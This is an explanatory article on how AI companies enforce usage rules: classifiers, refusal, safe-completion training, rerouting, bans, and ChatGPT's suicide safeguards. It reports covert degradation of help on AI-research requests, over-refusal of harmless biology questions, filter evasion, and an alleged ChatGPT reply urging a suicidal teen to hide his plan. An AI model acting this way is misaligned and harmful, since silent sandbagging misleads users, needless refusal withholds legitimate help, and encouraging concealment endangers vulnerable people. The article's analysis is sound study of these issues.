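# How AI products enforce their rules: refusal, warning, disclosure and escalation on different deployment surfaces

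## What an AI product can do when a request or a user raises concern

Companies that offer AI chatbots, coding assistants and similar products set rules for their use and build ways to enforce them into the products. The best-known way is refusal, which means declining the request. A product can also answer in part, pass the question to a weaker model, ask for a passport, close an account or contact the police. These are all enforcement actions, meaning anything a product does to a response, a session or an account because of a rule or a risk.

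Most enforcement actions depend on the product built around the model. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text; it keeps no customer records and cannot suspend anyone. The application layer handles those tasks. It consists of the product's filters, interface, accounts, human reviewers and procedures. A deployment surface is the form in which people or software reach the model, such as a chat app, a coding tool, a triage service for patients, or an API (application programming interface), which lets another company's software send requests to the model and receive the replies. One model often serves many surfaces, and the same request can be handled differently on each.

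### Three places where rules act

AI companies enforce some rules by training the model to follow them. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how safeguards staff at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, work with the teams that train the model so that it learns to decline help with harmful illegal activity and to discuss sensitive subjects with care. What the model learns in training applies on every surface, but changing it takes more training. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, it found that some replies to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had become worse. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), the company largely fixed this by rewriting the standing instructions in its own chat app, and left the change in training to later releases. Such a fix does not apply to products that other companies build on the model.

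The provider, the company that supplies the model, also runs filters and manages accounts. Its main tool is the classifier, an automated system that sorts inputs, outputs or actions into allowed, doubtful and forbidden. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during a conversation, each to detect one type of harm. A flag from one of them can change or stop a single reply. Staff also investigate patterns of violations and can then act on the account.

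A third set of rules belongs to the deployer, the company that builds a product on the model and offers it to end users. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is both provider and deployer. A firm that builds a homework helper on OpenAI's API makes its own decisions about who may sign up and what they may type. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI advises deployers to require a log-in, limit the length of inputs, replace free text with drop-down menus where possible, and have a person review outputs before anyone relies on them. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* suggests that deployers warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break the rules. Much of this is advice, so two products built on the same model can treat their users very differently.

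### The enforcement actions

The list below runs roughly from the least to the most intrusive action. The early entries affect a single reply, later ones affect a session or an account, and the last affects the user's life outside the product.

1. Safe completion. The model gives as much help as the safety rules allow and leaves out the dangerous part. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI gives the case of historical or educational questions about violence, which ChatGPT should discuss without detailed operational instructions. The next section covers the training behind this.
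2. Refusal. The model declines. ChatGPT should do so when a user asks for help in planning an attack.
3. Steering. The product adds instructions of its own to what the model reads. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can automatically insert extra text into Claude's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany a conversation.
4. Warning. The product tells users that they appear to be breaking the rules. OpenAI explains in *Why did I receive a warning about my account* that its warning is a notice and not a suspension, though further violations can cost the user the account.
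5. Disclosure. The product tells users a fact about itself. A companion chatbot, for instance, displays a reminder that it is software.
6. Rerouting. The product sends a flagged request to a different, usually less capable, model. As Anthropic describes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a virology question put to Fable 5 may go to the weaker Claude Opus 5.
7. Approval or identity check. The product waits until someone confirms an action or proves who they are. By April 2026 Anthropic was asking some users whose activity looked fraudulent or abusive for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026).
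8. Ending a chat. The conversation closes and the account stays open. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 gained this ability in August 2025 for extreme cases of persistent abuse, as Jackson (2025) reported in *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect ‘Model Welfare’*.
9. Suspension. The provider pauses access. Anthropic can put a whole organisation on hold over unusual activity, and members can then request a review, as it explains in *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.
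10. Ban. The provider ends access. OpenAI may also close the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones.
11. Referral to a person or authority. This is a form of escalation, which means passing a case to a person or body outside the automated exchange. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States, by the count in its *System Trust and Reporting*.

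Some measures fall between these steps. Anthropic says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may apply more sensitive filters to repeat violators and lift them after a period of few or no violations. Before releasing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic judged that spammers could exploit it and prepared a way to disable only that tool for suspect accounts. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing a particular piece of content. *Transparency & content moderation* lists legal requirements, severity and past violations among the factors that determine which action OpenAI takes.

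The order is debatable, especially when the user cannot see that anything has happened. At its launch, Fable 5 had a safeguard that made its help less effective on requests aimed at building the most advanced language models, without notifying the user. The newsletter Understanding AI collected reactions in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, including one from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model that silently becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned". Within two days Anthropic promised to switch to visible rerouting. Its explanation, quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), was that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and so catch fewer harmless requests. This argument has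 some merit, but a researcher whose answers get worse without notice has no way to spot a mistake, let alone contest it, and Anthropic itself conceded that it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

### What differs from one surface to another

The visible version of Fable 5's safeguards uses the same classifiers on every surface but handles flagged requests differently. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, Anthropic automatically reroutes a flagged request to another model and tells the user which model answered. On the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and sends the developer's software a structured reason. The developer can choose to have a second model take over. The API presumably works this way because a program cannot easily interpret a notice written for people, and its developer may have tested it with only one model.

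What a product can do depends partly on who the user is. A consumer chat app serves the general public, including children, and may know little about its users beyond what they type. On an API, the provider's customer is a company, and the end users are that company's users. Anthropic bases its API warnings on the level of violations across the customer's entire account, so a few people can bring a warning on a whole business. To help limit this, OpenAI invites deployers to attach a safety identifier, a scrambled code for one end user, to each request so that it can trace abuse to that person. Providers can also loosen the rules for users who pass checks on identity and purpose, an arrangement known as verified access. Anthropic describes one example, its Life Sciences Verification Program, in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Research organisations that pass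 the program's checks can use Anthropic's most capable models for their own work.

Surfaces also differ in how much context the product has. OpenAI observes that a single message may look harmless even when a long conversation, or several of them, suggests danger. An app that stores a user's history can detect such a pattern, but a service that handles each request in isolation will miss it. This is one reason Anthropic requires all traffic to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, including business traffic, to be retained for 30 days, a policy it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Checking more material can also lead to mistakes. Fable 5's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic warns in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

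When a chatbot only produces text, a person decides what to do with it, but an agent that runs commands, sends messages or moves money can do damage before anyone reads its output, so it has to be checked before it acts. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from automating high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and medicine without human review.

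The same policies require a licensed professional to be involved when a tool gives the kind of tailored advice that needs a licence. A doctor has a fair chance of recognising a program's bad suggestion, much better than that of a patient alone at home. But the professional is a safeguard only if they can check the output. OpenAI recommends that an application that summarises notes give the reviewer easy access to the originals.

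Finally, some errors are easy to undo. If Fable 5 reroutes a question, the user can reword it and switch back. The user can also turn off automatic switching, so that a flagged request pauses the chat instead. A successful appeal restores a banned account, but it doesn't make up for the weeks without access. Other errors can't be undone, such as a police visit to an innocent person's home or a coding agent's deletion of the only copy of a database.

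### False alarms, missed cases and the cost of acting on a flag

A classifier produces a false positive when it treats a harmless case as harmful, and a false negative when it treats a harmful case as harmless. Making a given classifier stricter usually reduces false negatives but increases false positives. Anthropic accepted more false positives when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, reasoning that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Understanding AI found that in the first days even "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology-related rerouting by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic reported that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but gave no figure for those it misses.

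Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose a product has 1 billion users, of whom 1,000 are dangerous. Its classifier catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

| Invented example | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Harmless users | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |
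| All users | 1,000,989 | 998,999,011 | 1,000,000,000 |

Of about 1 million flags, 990 are correct, or roughly one in a thousand. Although the classifier labels 99.9% of all users correctly, a person it flags is almost certainly harmless. For even half the flags to be correct, the classifier's false-positive rate would have to fall about a thousandfold, to one in a million.

How the company should act on these flags depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each flag sends one question to a weaker model, about a million people get a somewhat worse answer, and the product withholds its best help from 990 dangerous ones. Many companies would accept that and automate the response. If each flag led to a ban, about a million harmless people would lose their accounts. If each led to a call to the police, the police would have to look into about a million innocent people. Actions that do more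 harm when mistaken therefore need more evidence than the flag. A later section on judging a product's enforcement derives the exact threshold from the harm each of the two errors does.

Interventions that each cause little inconvenience can still add up. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions at launch, which was enough to annoy customers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes requests between models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic also charges for certain requests that it blocks before any reply, so some users pay for requests blocked by mistake, though these charges apply only in the categories where it says false positives are rarest.

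A second check can provide further evidence. In the invented example, a second test with the same accuracy, applied only to the flagged users, would leave about 980 dangerous people and 1,000 harmless ones, so about half the remaining flags would be right. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. A reviewer who sees only the ambiguous sentence that the classifier flagged may well make the same mistake. At OpenAI, trained staff therefore assess a flagged case together with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. The company investigates a limited subset of cases more deeply, and notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

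Companies can't have people read every conversation, so an automated system has to decide which ones they read first. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheap way of doing this at Anthropic. After each reply, Claude is briefly instructed to assess the safety of the conversation, and its answer includes a priority score for human review. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures are measured against the other classifier's judgments, not confirmed harm. At that false-positive rate, a billion harmless conversations would produce 10 million false flags. This is tolerable when flags only determine what people review first, but far too high for flags to be grounds for a ban.

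Review can also come after the action, through appeals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, or about 11% of the appeals. In the previous half-year it overturned 1,700 bans on 52,000 appeals, or about 3%. These rates don't show what share of all bans were wrong, because appeals in the first half of 2026 amounted to 3.5% of bans. Many of the other accounts may have belonged to spammers who opened new ones, and some to people who had done nothing wrong and gave up.

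## Partial answers in place of refusals in ChatGPT

Companies train models to refuse by rewarding them for answering acceptable requests and declining unacceptable ones. OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT this way. With GPT-5, released in August 2025, it switched to safe-completion training, which also rewards safe partial answers.

### Why a yes-or-no rule fails on dual-use questions

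*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), the OpenAI paper that introduced the method, illustrates the problem with a user's question about what current, battery, wire length and circuit resistance will reliably ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The question is called dual-use because someone preparing a fireworks display needs these facts, and so does someone building a bomb. It reads like a physics exercise and mentions no purpose. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered it in full, with calculations and a parts list. When asked for the same facts in plainer words, starting with how to light the charge from a distance, o3 said only that it couldn't help.

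Yuan and colleagues label the second version malicious, but neither version states a bad purpose, and the second is only blunter. Because o3 judged intent from the wording, it gave the details to a person who wrote like an engineer but would have refused a hobbyist who wrote less technically.

If a model can only comply or refuse, moving the line between the two only trades missed dangers for over-refusal, as it does with a classifier. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. A model can often answer a virology question safely in general terms, but an all-or-nothing rule doesn't allow that.

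GPT-5 declined to give the figures requested in the technical version of the fireworks question. It explained that they could enable harm and referred the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data sheets and certified firing systems. It also offered to draft a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template with symbols in place of numbers. This answer is safer than o3's but less useful to a professional with honest intentions, although it does point to where the figures are.

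### How the training works

The training has two stages and builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o3. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of what makes an answer safe or unsafe.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. To produce the examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the specification, and tells it to consult the specification and write out its reasoning before answering. Another model checks the answers against the specification, and OpenAI discards the unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the specification in the prompt, so that it learns to apply the rules without being given them.

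Under deliberative alignment, the model had instructions to either comply or refuse. The new instructions add a middle option, which is to give general guidance without operational detail when the content is restricted but not forbidden. The model still answers harmless requests directly. If it can't safely help even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests an alternative.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In refusal training, the score depended on whether the model had correctly refused. In safe-completion training, two reward models, which are models that grade answers, each supply a number from 0 to 1. The safety score *s* is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the specification, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for a minor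 one. The helpfulness score *h* is high if the answer does what the user asked. It is also high if the answer helps indirectly, for example with useful alternatives or a well-explained refusal. The reward for answer *i* is the product of the two:

*rᵢ = hᵢ · sᵢ*

Here are some invented scores for replies to the fireworks question:

| Reply | Helpfulness *h* | Safety *s* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
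| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and where to find the data | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

The general guidance gets the highest reward, so training makes replies like it more common. For a harmless question, such as why fireworks have different colours, a full answer might score 0.9 on helpfulness and 1 on safety. Its reward would be 0.9, higher than a vaguer reply would get.

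The reward formula can favour a mild violation of the safety policy, although Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to that policy. Suppose another reply to the fireworks question reveals a little of the restricted detail and scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety. Its reward is 0.72, compared with 0.6 for the fully safe reply. Whether a violation raises the reward depends on how much helpfulness it adds and how harshly the safety model grades borderline answers.

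OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused any prompt that sought, or came too close to seeking, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Under the new policy, the test is whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. A question about how car thieves work can therefore get a broad overview of well-known methods. If the user states a harmful intent, such as a plan to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to give even information that the policy otherwise allows.

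### OpenAI's two comparisons

OpenAI first compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. These models differ in architecture, training data and general ability, so the new safety training may not explain every difference in their results. To isolate its effect, OpenAI then trained two models similar to its o4-mini that differed only in their safety training, with one trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions.

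All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, four times per prompt. Two-thirds of the prompts concerned illicit activity. An automated grader labeled each prompt benign, dual-use or malicious based only on its text, and labeled each answer safe or unsafe. It then rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 (a bare refusal or an irrelevant reply) to 4 (a full and detailed answer).

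In the matched pair, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3 in all three groups, and its safety score was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones.

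The scale probably explains much of the measured increase in help for malicious users. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety advice scores 2, and one with suitable alternatives can score 3, so a model can gain two points without giving malicious users anything they asked for. The increase is also weak evidence of better service, because OpenAI trained the model to offer alternatives and then graded it on a scale that gives higher scores for them.

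Human reviewers' judgments are more persuasive. OpenAI had outside reviewers compare pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five of them judged each pair without seeing OpenAI's safety policy or knowing which model had written which answer.

| Reviewers' judgment | Matched pair: refusals | Matched pair: safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
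| Answer is more helpful than the other model's | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

In the remaining helpfulness comparisons, reviewers called a tie. By their account, the new training improved safety a little and helpfulness a lot.

The results were less consistent for GPT-5's faster version, which OpenAI compared with GPT-4o. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI credits safe completions with a significant improvement on requests for illicit advice. The model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content, although OpenAI judged the failures in the sexual category to be minor.

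### What a partial answer can give away or conceal

A partial answer may give a malicious user something useful, which a flat refusal does not. To find out how much harm the models' mistakes could do, OpenAI had a grader rate the unsafe answers from negligible to high, by how serious and how likely the harm would be. The grader did not have OpenAI's safety policy. In both comparisons, the unsafe answers from the models with safe-completion training were less severe. The clearest figures are for 620 prompts related to biological risk, where 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were rated moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. That is a drop of about two-thirds, and because GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, the rate of seriously harmful answers across all the prompts fell by even more.

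This is a good reply to part of the objection. When a model that either complies or refuses misjudges a user, it tends to answer in full, whereas a model designed to give general guidance usually reveals less when it goes too far. However, in the matched pair, the safe-completion model gave unsafe answers to malicious prompts about illicit activity slightly more often than the other model did. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably mild.

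OpenAI graded the severity of each answer separately, so its tests could miss a user who gathers general guidance across several acceptable answers that are dangerous in combination. Yuan and colleagues note that attackers often begin with a general discussion and then push towards specifics.

Even a partial answer may be unsafe for some requests. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, examined an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model sometimes replaced a dangerous input with a harmless one and then gave help that could still be applied to dangerous inputs. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test.

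A partial answer can also mislead an honest user who doesn't realise that something is missing. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix and gets a general overview might take it for the complete list. GPT-5's fireworks reply avoids this by saying what it withholds, and the helpfulness score rewards transparent refusals. But the middle option, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, does not require the model to mention an omission. The severity ratings don't capture this problem because they measure how dangerous an answer is, not whether its reader noticed the gap.

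### How users react to refusals

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, studied how people respond to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the United States, each of whom rated eight chatbot replies, for a total of 3,840 ratings. Before each reply, participants read a query and a motive to adopt. With a request for classic jokes, for example, they might be compiling a light-hearted coffee-table book or looking for material to offend a particular group. GPT-4o had written the replies in advance, in five styles:

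- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal with an offer of related information
- a partial answer
- a full answer

Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and how frustrating it was.

Participants liked full answers best, even when playing someone with a malicious motive. Every other style lowered the ratings, and flat refusals lowered them the most. Partial answers reduced positive ratings, such as satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again, by less than half as much as flat refusals did. Refusals that gave reasons or offered something related fell in between. How well a reply matched participants' expectations explained the largest share of the variation in ratings, while the motive had a negligible effect.

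GPT-5's fireworks reply opens with an apology and a refusal before it offers alternatives, so it belongs with the refusals that offer related information, which Zheng and colleagues' participants liked less than partial answers. The partial answers were deliberately vague, seemed cooperative and did not state that anything was being withheld, yet participants rated them as more transparent than flat refusals. A company that trained its model on user ratings alone could end up with a pleasant but evasive chatbot. It might do better to keep the refusal explicit and improve what comes with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a technique for steering models towards refusals that include explanations and constructive alternatives.

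Ratings are also a poor guide because a company has little reason to please malicious users. Participants playing users with a malicious motive reacted more negatively to a justified refusal than those playing users with a harmless motive did to a mistaken one. The study used single exchanges, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that participants stayed in role. Real users who urgently need an answer may be much less patient with a vague one.

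Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that they seldom gave partial answers. The reward signals used in training may be one cause, since the six reward models in the study often scored partial answers below every kind of refusal. OpenAI counteracts this by rewarding indirect help.

### Safe completions in 2026

OpenAI still organises its safety tests around the term "safe completion". The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, has a section called "Safe Completions", as do *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both published in October. The main measure in the September card is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's reply and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. A flat refusal passes this test, so a high rate doesn't show that a model gives partial answers. In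 2025 OpenAI gave a similar measure the clearer name "not_unsafe".

Direct counts of partial answers have been much lower. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), a test that combines images and text, the GPT-5 models had the highest rate of safe completions, averaging only 7.9%. The larger models in the test still mostly either refused or complied. These figures predate GPT-6, and models may behave differently when a request includes an image. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) offers a more direct test of newer models. It contains benign, dual-use and malicious versions of the same task, so researchers can see whether a model adjusts its help to the user's purpose.

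OpenAI tests for over-refusal separately. It found GPT-6 Astra safer than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on harmful requests and more helpful on legitimate ones, with fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats. It has also extended its safe-completion tests to agents. These tests check the model's actions as well as its final reply, because a harmless reply may follow a harmful action.

ChatGPT's answers now depend more on who the user is. If OpenAI believes a user is under 18, the model applies stricter limits on subjects such as eating disorders and dangerous challenges. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk. Safe-completion training was meant to reduce the model's reliance on guesses about intent, but these measures partly reintroduce judgments about the user. Those judgments may rest on better evidence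 than the wording of one prompt, but a user flagged by mistake will get less help with legitimate work.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that, before the November release, OpenAI changed when both models refuse high-risk requests. The company did so because it had found the models less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

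## ChatGPT users at risk of suicide

Safe-completion training limits what a model reveals in a single answer. A user who talks about suicide over weeks or months may also need help from another person. OpenAI added several measures for such users after August 2025, when the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued the company.

### The Raine lawsuit

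Matthew and Maria Raine filed their case in San Francisco Superior Court. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that GPT-4o, the model Adam used, was defectively designed and that OpenAI failed to warn users of the danger. They want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors and other vulnerable people.

According to the complaint, Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. OpenAI's moderation software scored each of his messages and images for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 messages, rising from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age. Yet ChatGPT allegedly discussed methods with him, urged him to hide signs of his plan from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. The Raines say OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT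 would refuse to reproduce the text of a copyrighted book.

Even if these figures are accurate, they don't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew how much danger Adam was in. Of the 377 flags, 23 had a confidence score above 90%, and 196 scored 50% or less. The last photo he uploaded, which showed his preparations, scored 0% for self-harm. The Raines write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" textbook warning signs, which implies that OpenAI had not run one. Their more convincing charge is that the company collected many signals about a child but did not combine them or alert a person to them.

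In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also argued he had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around its filters. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the original complaint quoted selectively from his chats. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only some of them sealed.

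The two accounts are partly compatible. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the original complaint, ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not. It could have referred Adam to help 100 times and still given him dangerous replies in between. The parties disagree about whether those replies contributed to his death, and whether his efforts to get around the filters relieve OpenAI of responsibility. His efforts to get around the filters seem a weak defence of the product's design, because some suicidal people will hide their intentions and a safeguard for them has to allow for that.

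On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The post did not discuss Adam's chats.

In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Raine case is among them, according to the court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In October, lawyers filed four more private suits that they expect to join the coordinated proceeding, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. When the families were in court in San Francisco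 in November, it was still an open question whether the law can hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

### From a supportive reply to a message to a friend

ChatGPT now has five main responses to a user who may be suicidal. The table lists them from the least to the most intrusive.

| Response | Trigger | Human review | Who learns what |
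|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | The model detects distress or a request for self-harm instructions | None | Only the user sees the reply |
| Crisis line | The user expresses suicidal intent or asks for self-harm instructions | None | Only the user sees the number or link |
| Rerouting | Software detects signs such as acute distress | None mentioned by OpenAI | OpenAI mentions no notice to anyone outside the chat |
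| Notice to parents | Signs of acute distress on a teenager's linked account | Not stated in OpenAI's 2026 announcements | Parents receive an alert; its contents are not stated there either |
| Notice to a trusted contact | Software detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | Trained staff review every case | The chosen adult learns that self-harm came up in a worrying way, but sees no chat text |

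OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. Classifiers also block replies that go against this training, with stricter limits for minors and logged-out users.

The Raines object to part of this approach. They say ChatGPT originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users space to feel heard and never to quit the conversation. In their view, OpenAI made this change to keep people using the product. They argue a reasonable system would have urged Adam to seek help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

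Refusing to give instructions for suicide is easy to defend, but refusing to talk at all could cut off someone who has just disclosed suicidal thoughts for the first time. However, a chatbot that is always ready to talk can take the place of people who could do more. A sample reply in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows this difficulty. Responding to a frightened user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, it gently disputes the belief, suggests a doctor, a friend or the 988 crisis line, and then invites the user to keep talking. That invitation may calm the user, or it may make calling someone seem less necessary.

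ChatGPT refers users in the United States to 988, those in Britain to the Samaritans, and others to an international directory of helplines. A later section covers a test of ChatGPT Health in which a similar crisis banner appears. Showing referrals like these readily makes sense because they do little harm when the model has misread the situation. But users can ignore them. According to OpenAI, Adam received more than 100 suggestions to seek help, so a product needs another response when the same suggestion keeps failing.

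Rerouting is one such option. In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to GPT-5 Thinking because that model applies safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Unlike rerouting in Anthropic's Fable 5, this does not send the user to a weaker model, so a false positive does little harm beyond a possible delay or change of tone.

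The last two responses involve people outside the chat. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that include alerts to parents about a linked teenager's account. The alerts work only if parents have set them up. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), the company reported "encouraging engagement from families" but did not say how many families had linked their accounts or how many alerts it had sent.

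Since May 2026 an adult user has been able to name another adult as a trusted contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The user names the contact in ChatGPT's settings, and the contact has one week to accept.
2. If software later detects a serious safety concern, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
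3. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewers share the concern, the contact receives a short message by email, text or in the app. It asks them to check in and links to expert advice on how to talk about suicide.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. It treats threats to other people differently, as the next section explains.

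### How many people, and how good are the replies?

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to Dataconomy (2025), so the estimate amounts to at least 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million weekly users. OpenAI did not update the percentage, but if it stayed the same, the number would be about 1.35 million people a week.

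These figures count people whose chats contain certain signs, many of whom may not be in immediate danger. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of something this rare. It also accepts some false positives to avoid missing too many real cases. A count of explicit signs, however, leaves out people who only hint at their plans. Adding up the weekly figures would not give a yearly total, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

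OpenAI published the estimate along with tests of an updated GPT-5. Outside mental health experts had reviewed OpenAI's detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in sensitive conversations. Psychiatrists and psychologists then judged answers from different models, including 630 on suicide and self-harm. They found that the new model gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o.

An automated grader rated 91% of the new model's answers compliant with OpenAI's guides in a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the version of GPT-5 released in August. The failure rate therefore fell by about three-fifths. OpenAI also estimated, from real ChatGPT traffic, a 65% fall in answers that did not fully comply.

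The clinicians' verdict is the most useful of the three because it doesn't depend on a model applying OpenAI's own guides, but it is still imprecise. Across all the mental health topics in the study, clinicians who rated the same answer agreed in 71% to 77% of cases. Two raters who chose between "desirable" and "undesirable" by tossing a coin would agree half the time. Some of the disagreement may reflect uncertainty among clinicians about what a good answer is, such as how long to keep talking before urging someone to call a helpline.

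OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to ordinary use. A failure could be anything from a clumsy phrase to dangerous instructions, and the percentages don't show how serious the failures were. None of these tests measure what happened to users afterwards, such as whether more of them called a helpline or spoke to a relative.

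### Why long conversations are harder

OpenAI wrote in its August 2025 post that parts of the safety training may "degrade" as a conversation gets longer, but did not explain why. In its example, a model correctly mentions a suicide hotline when a user first expresses intent, but after many more messages gives an answer that breaks its rules.

The way language models work suggests some likely reasons. A model produces each reply from the text of the conversation so far. After hundreds of messages, an early statement of suicidal intent is a small part of that text, and the model may attend mostly to a harmless-looking question. The text also includes the model's earlier replies, and any that were too accommodating make similar replies more likely. Safety training that relies mostly on short exchanges would not prepare a model well for either problem.

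Filters that score each message separately also miss signs of risk that emerge only across several messages. A model in a new chat may have no record of what the user disclosed in the previous one.

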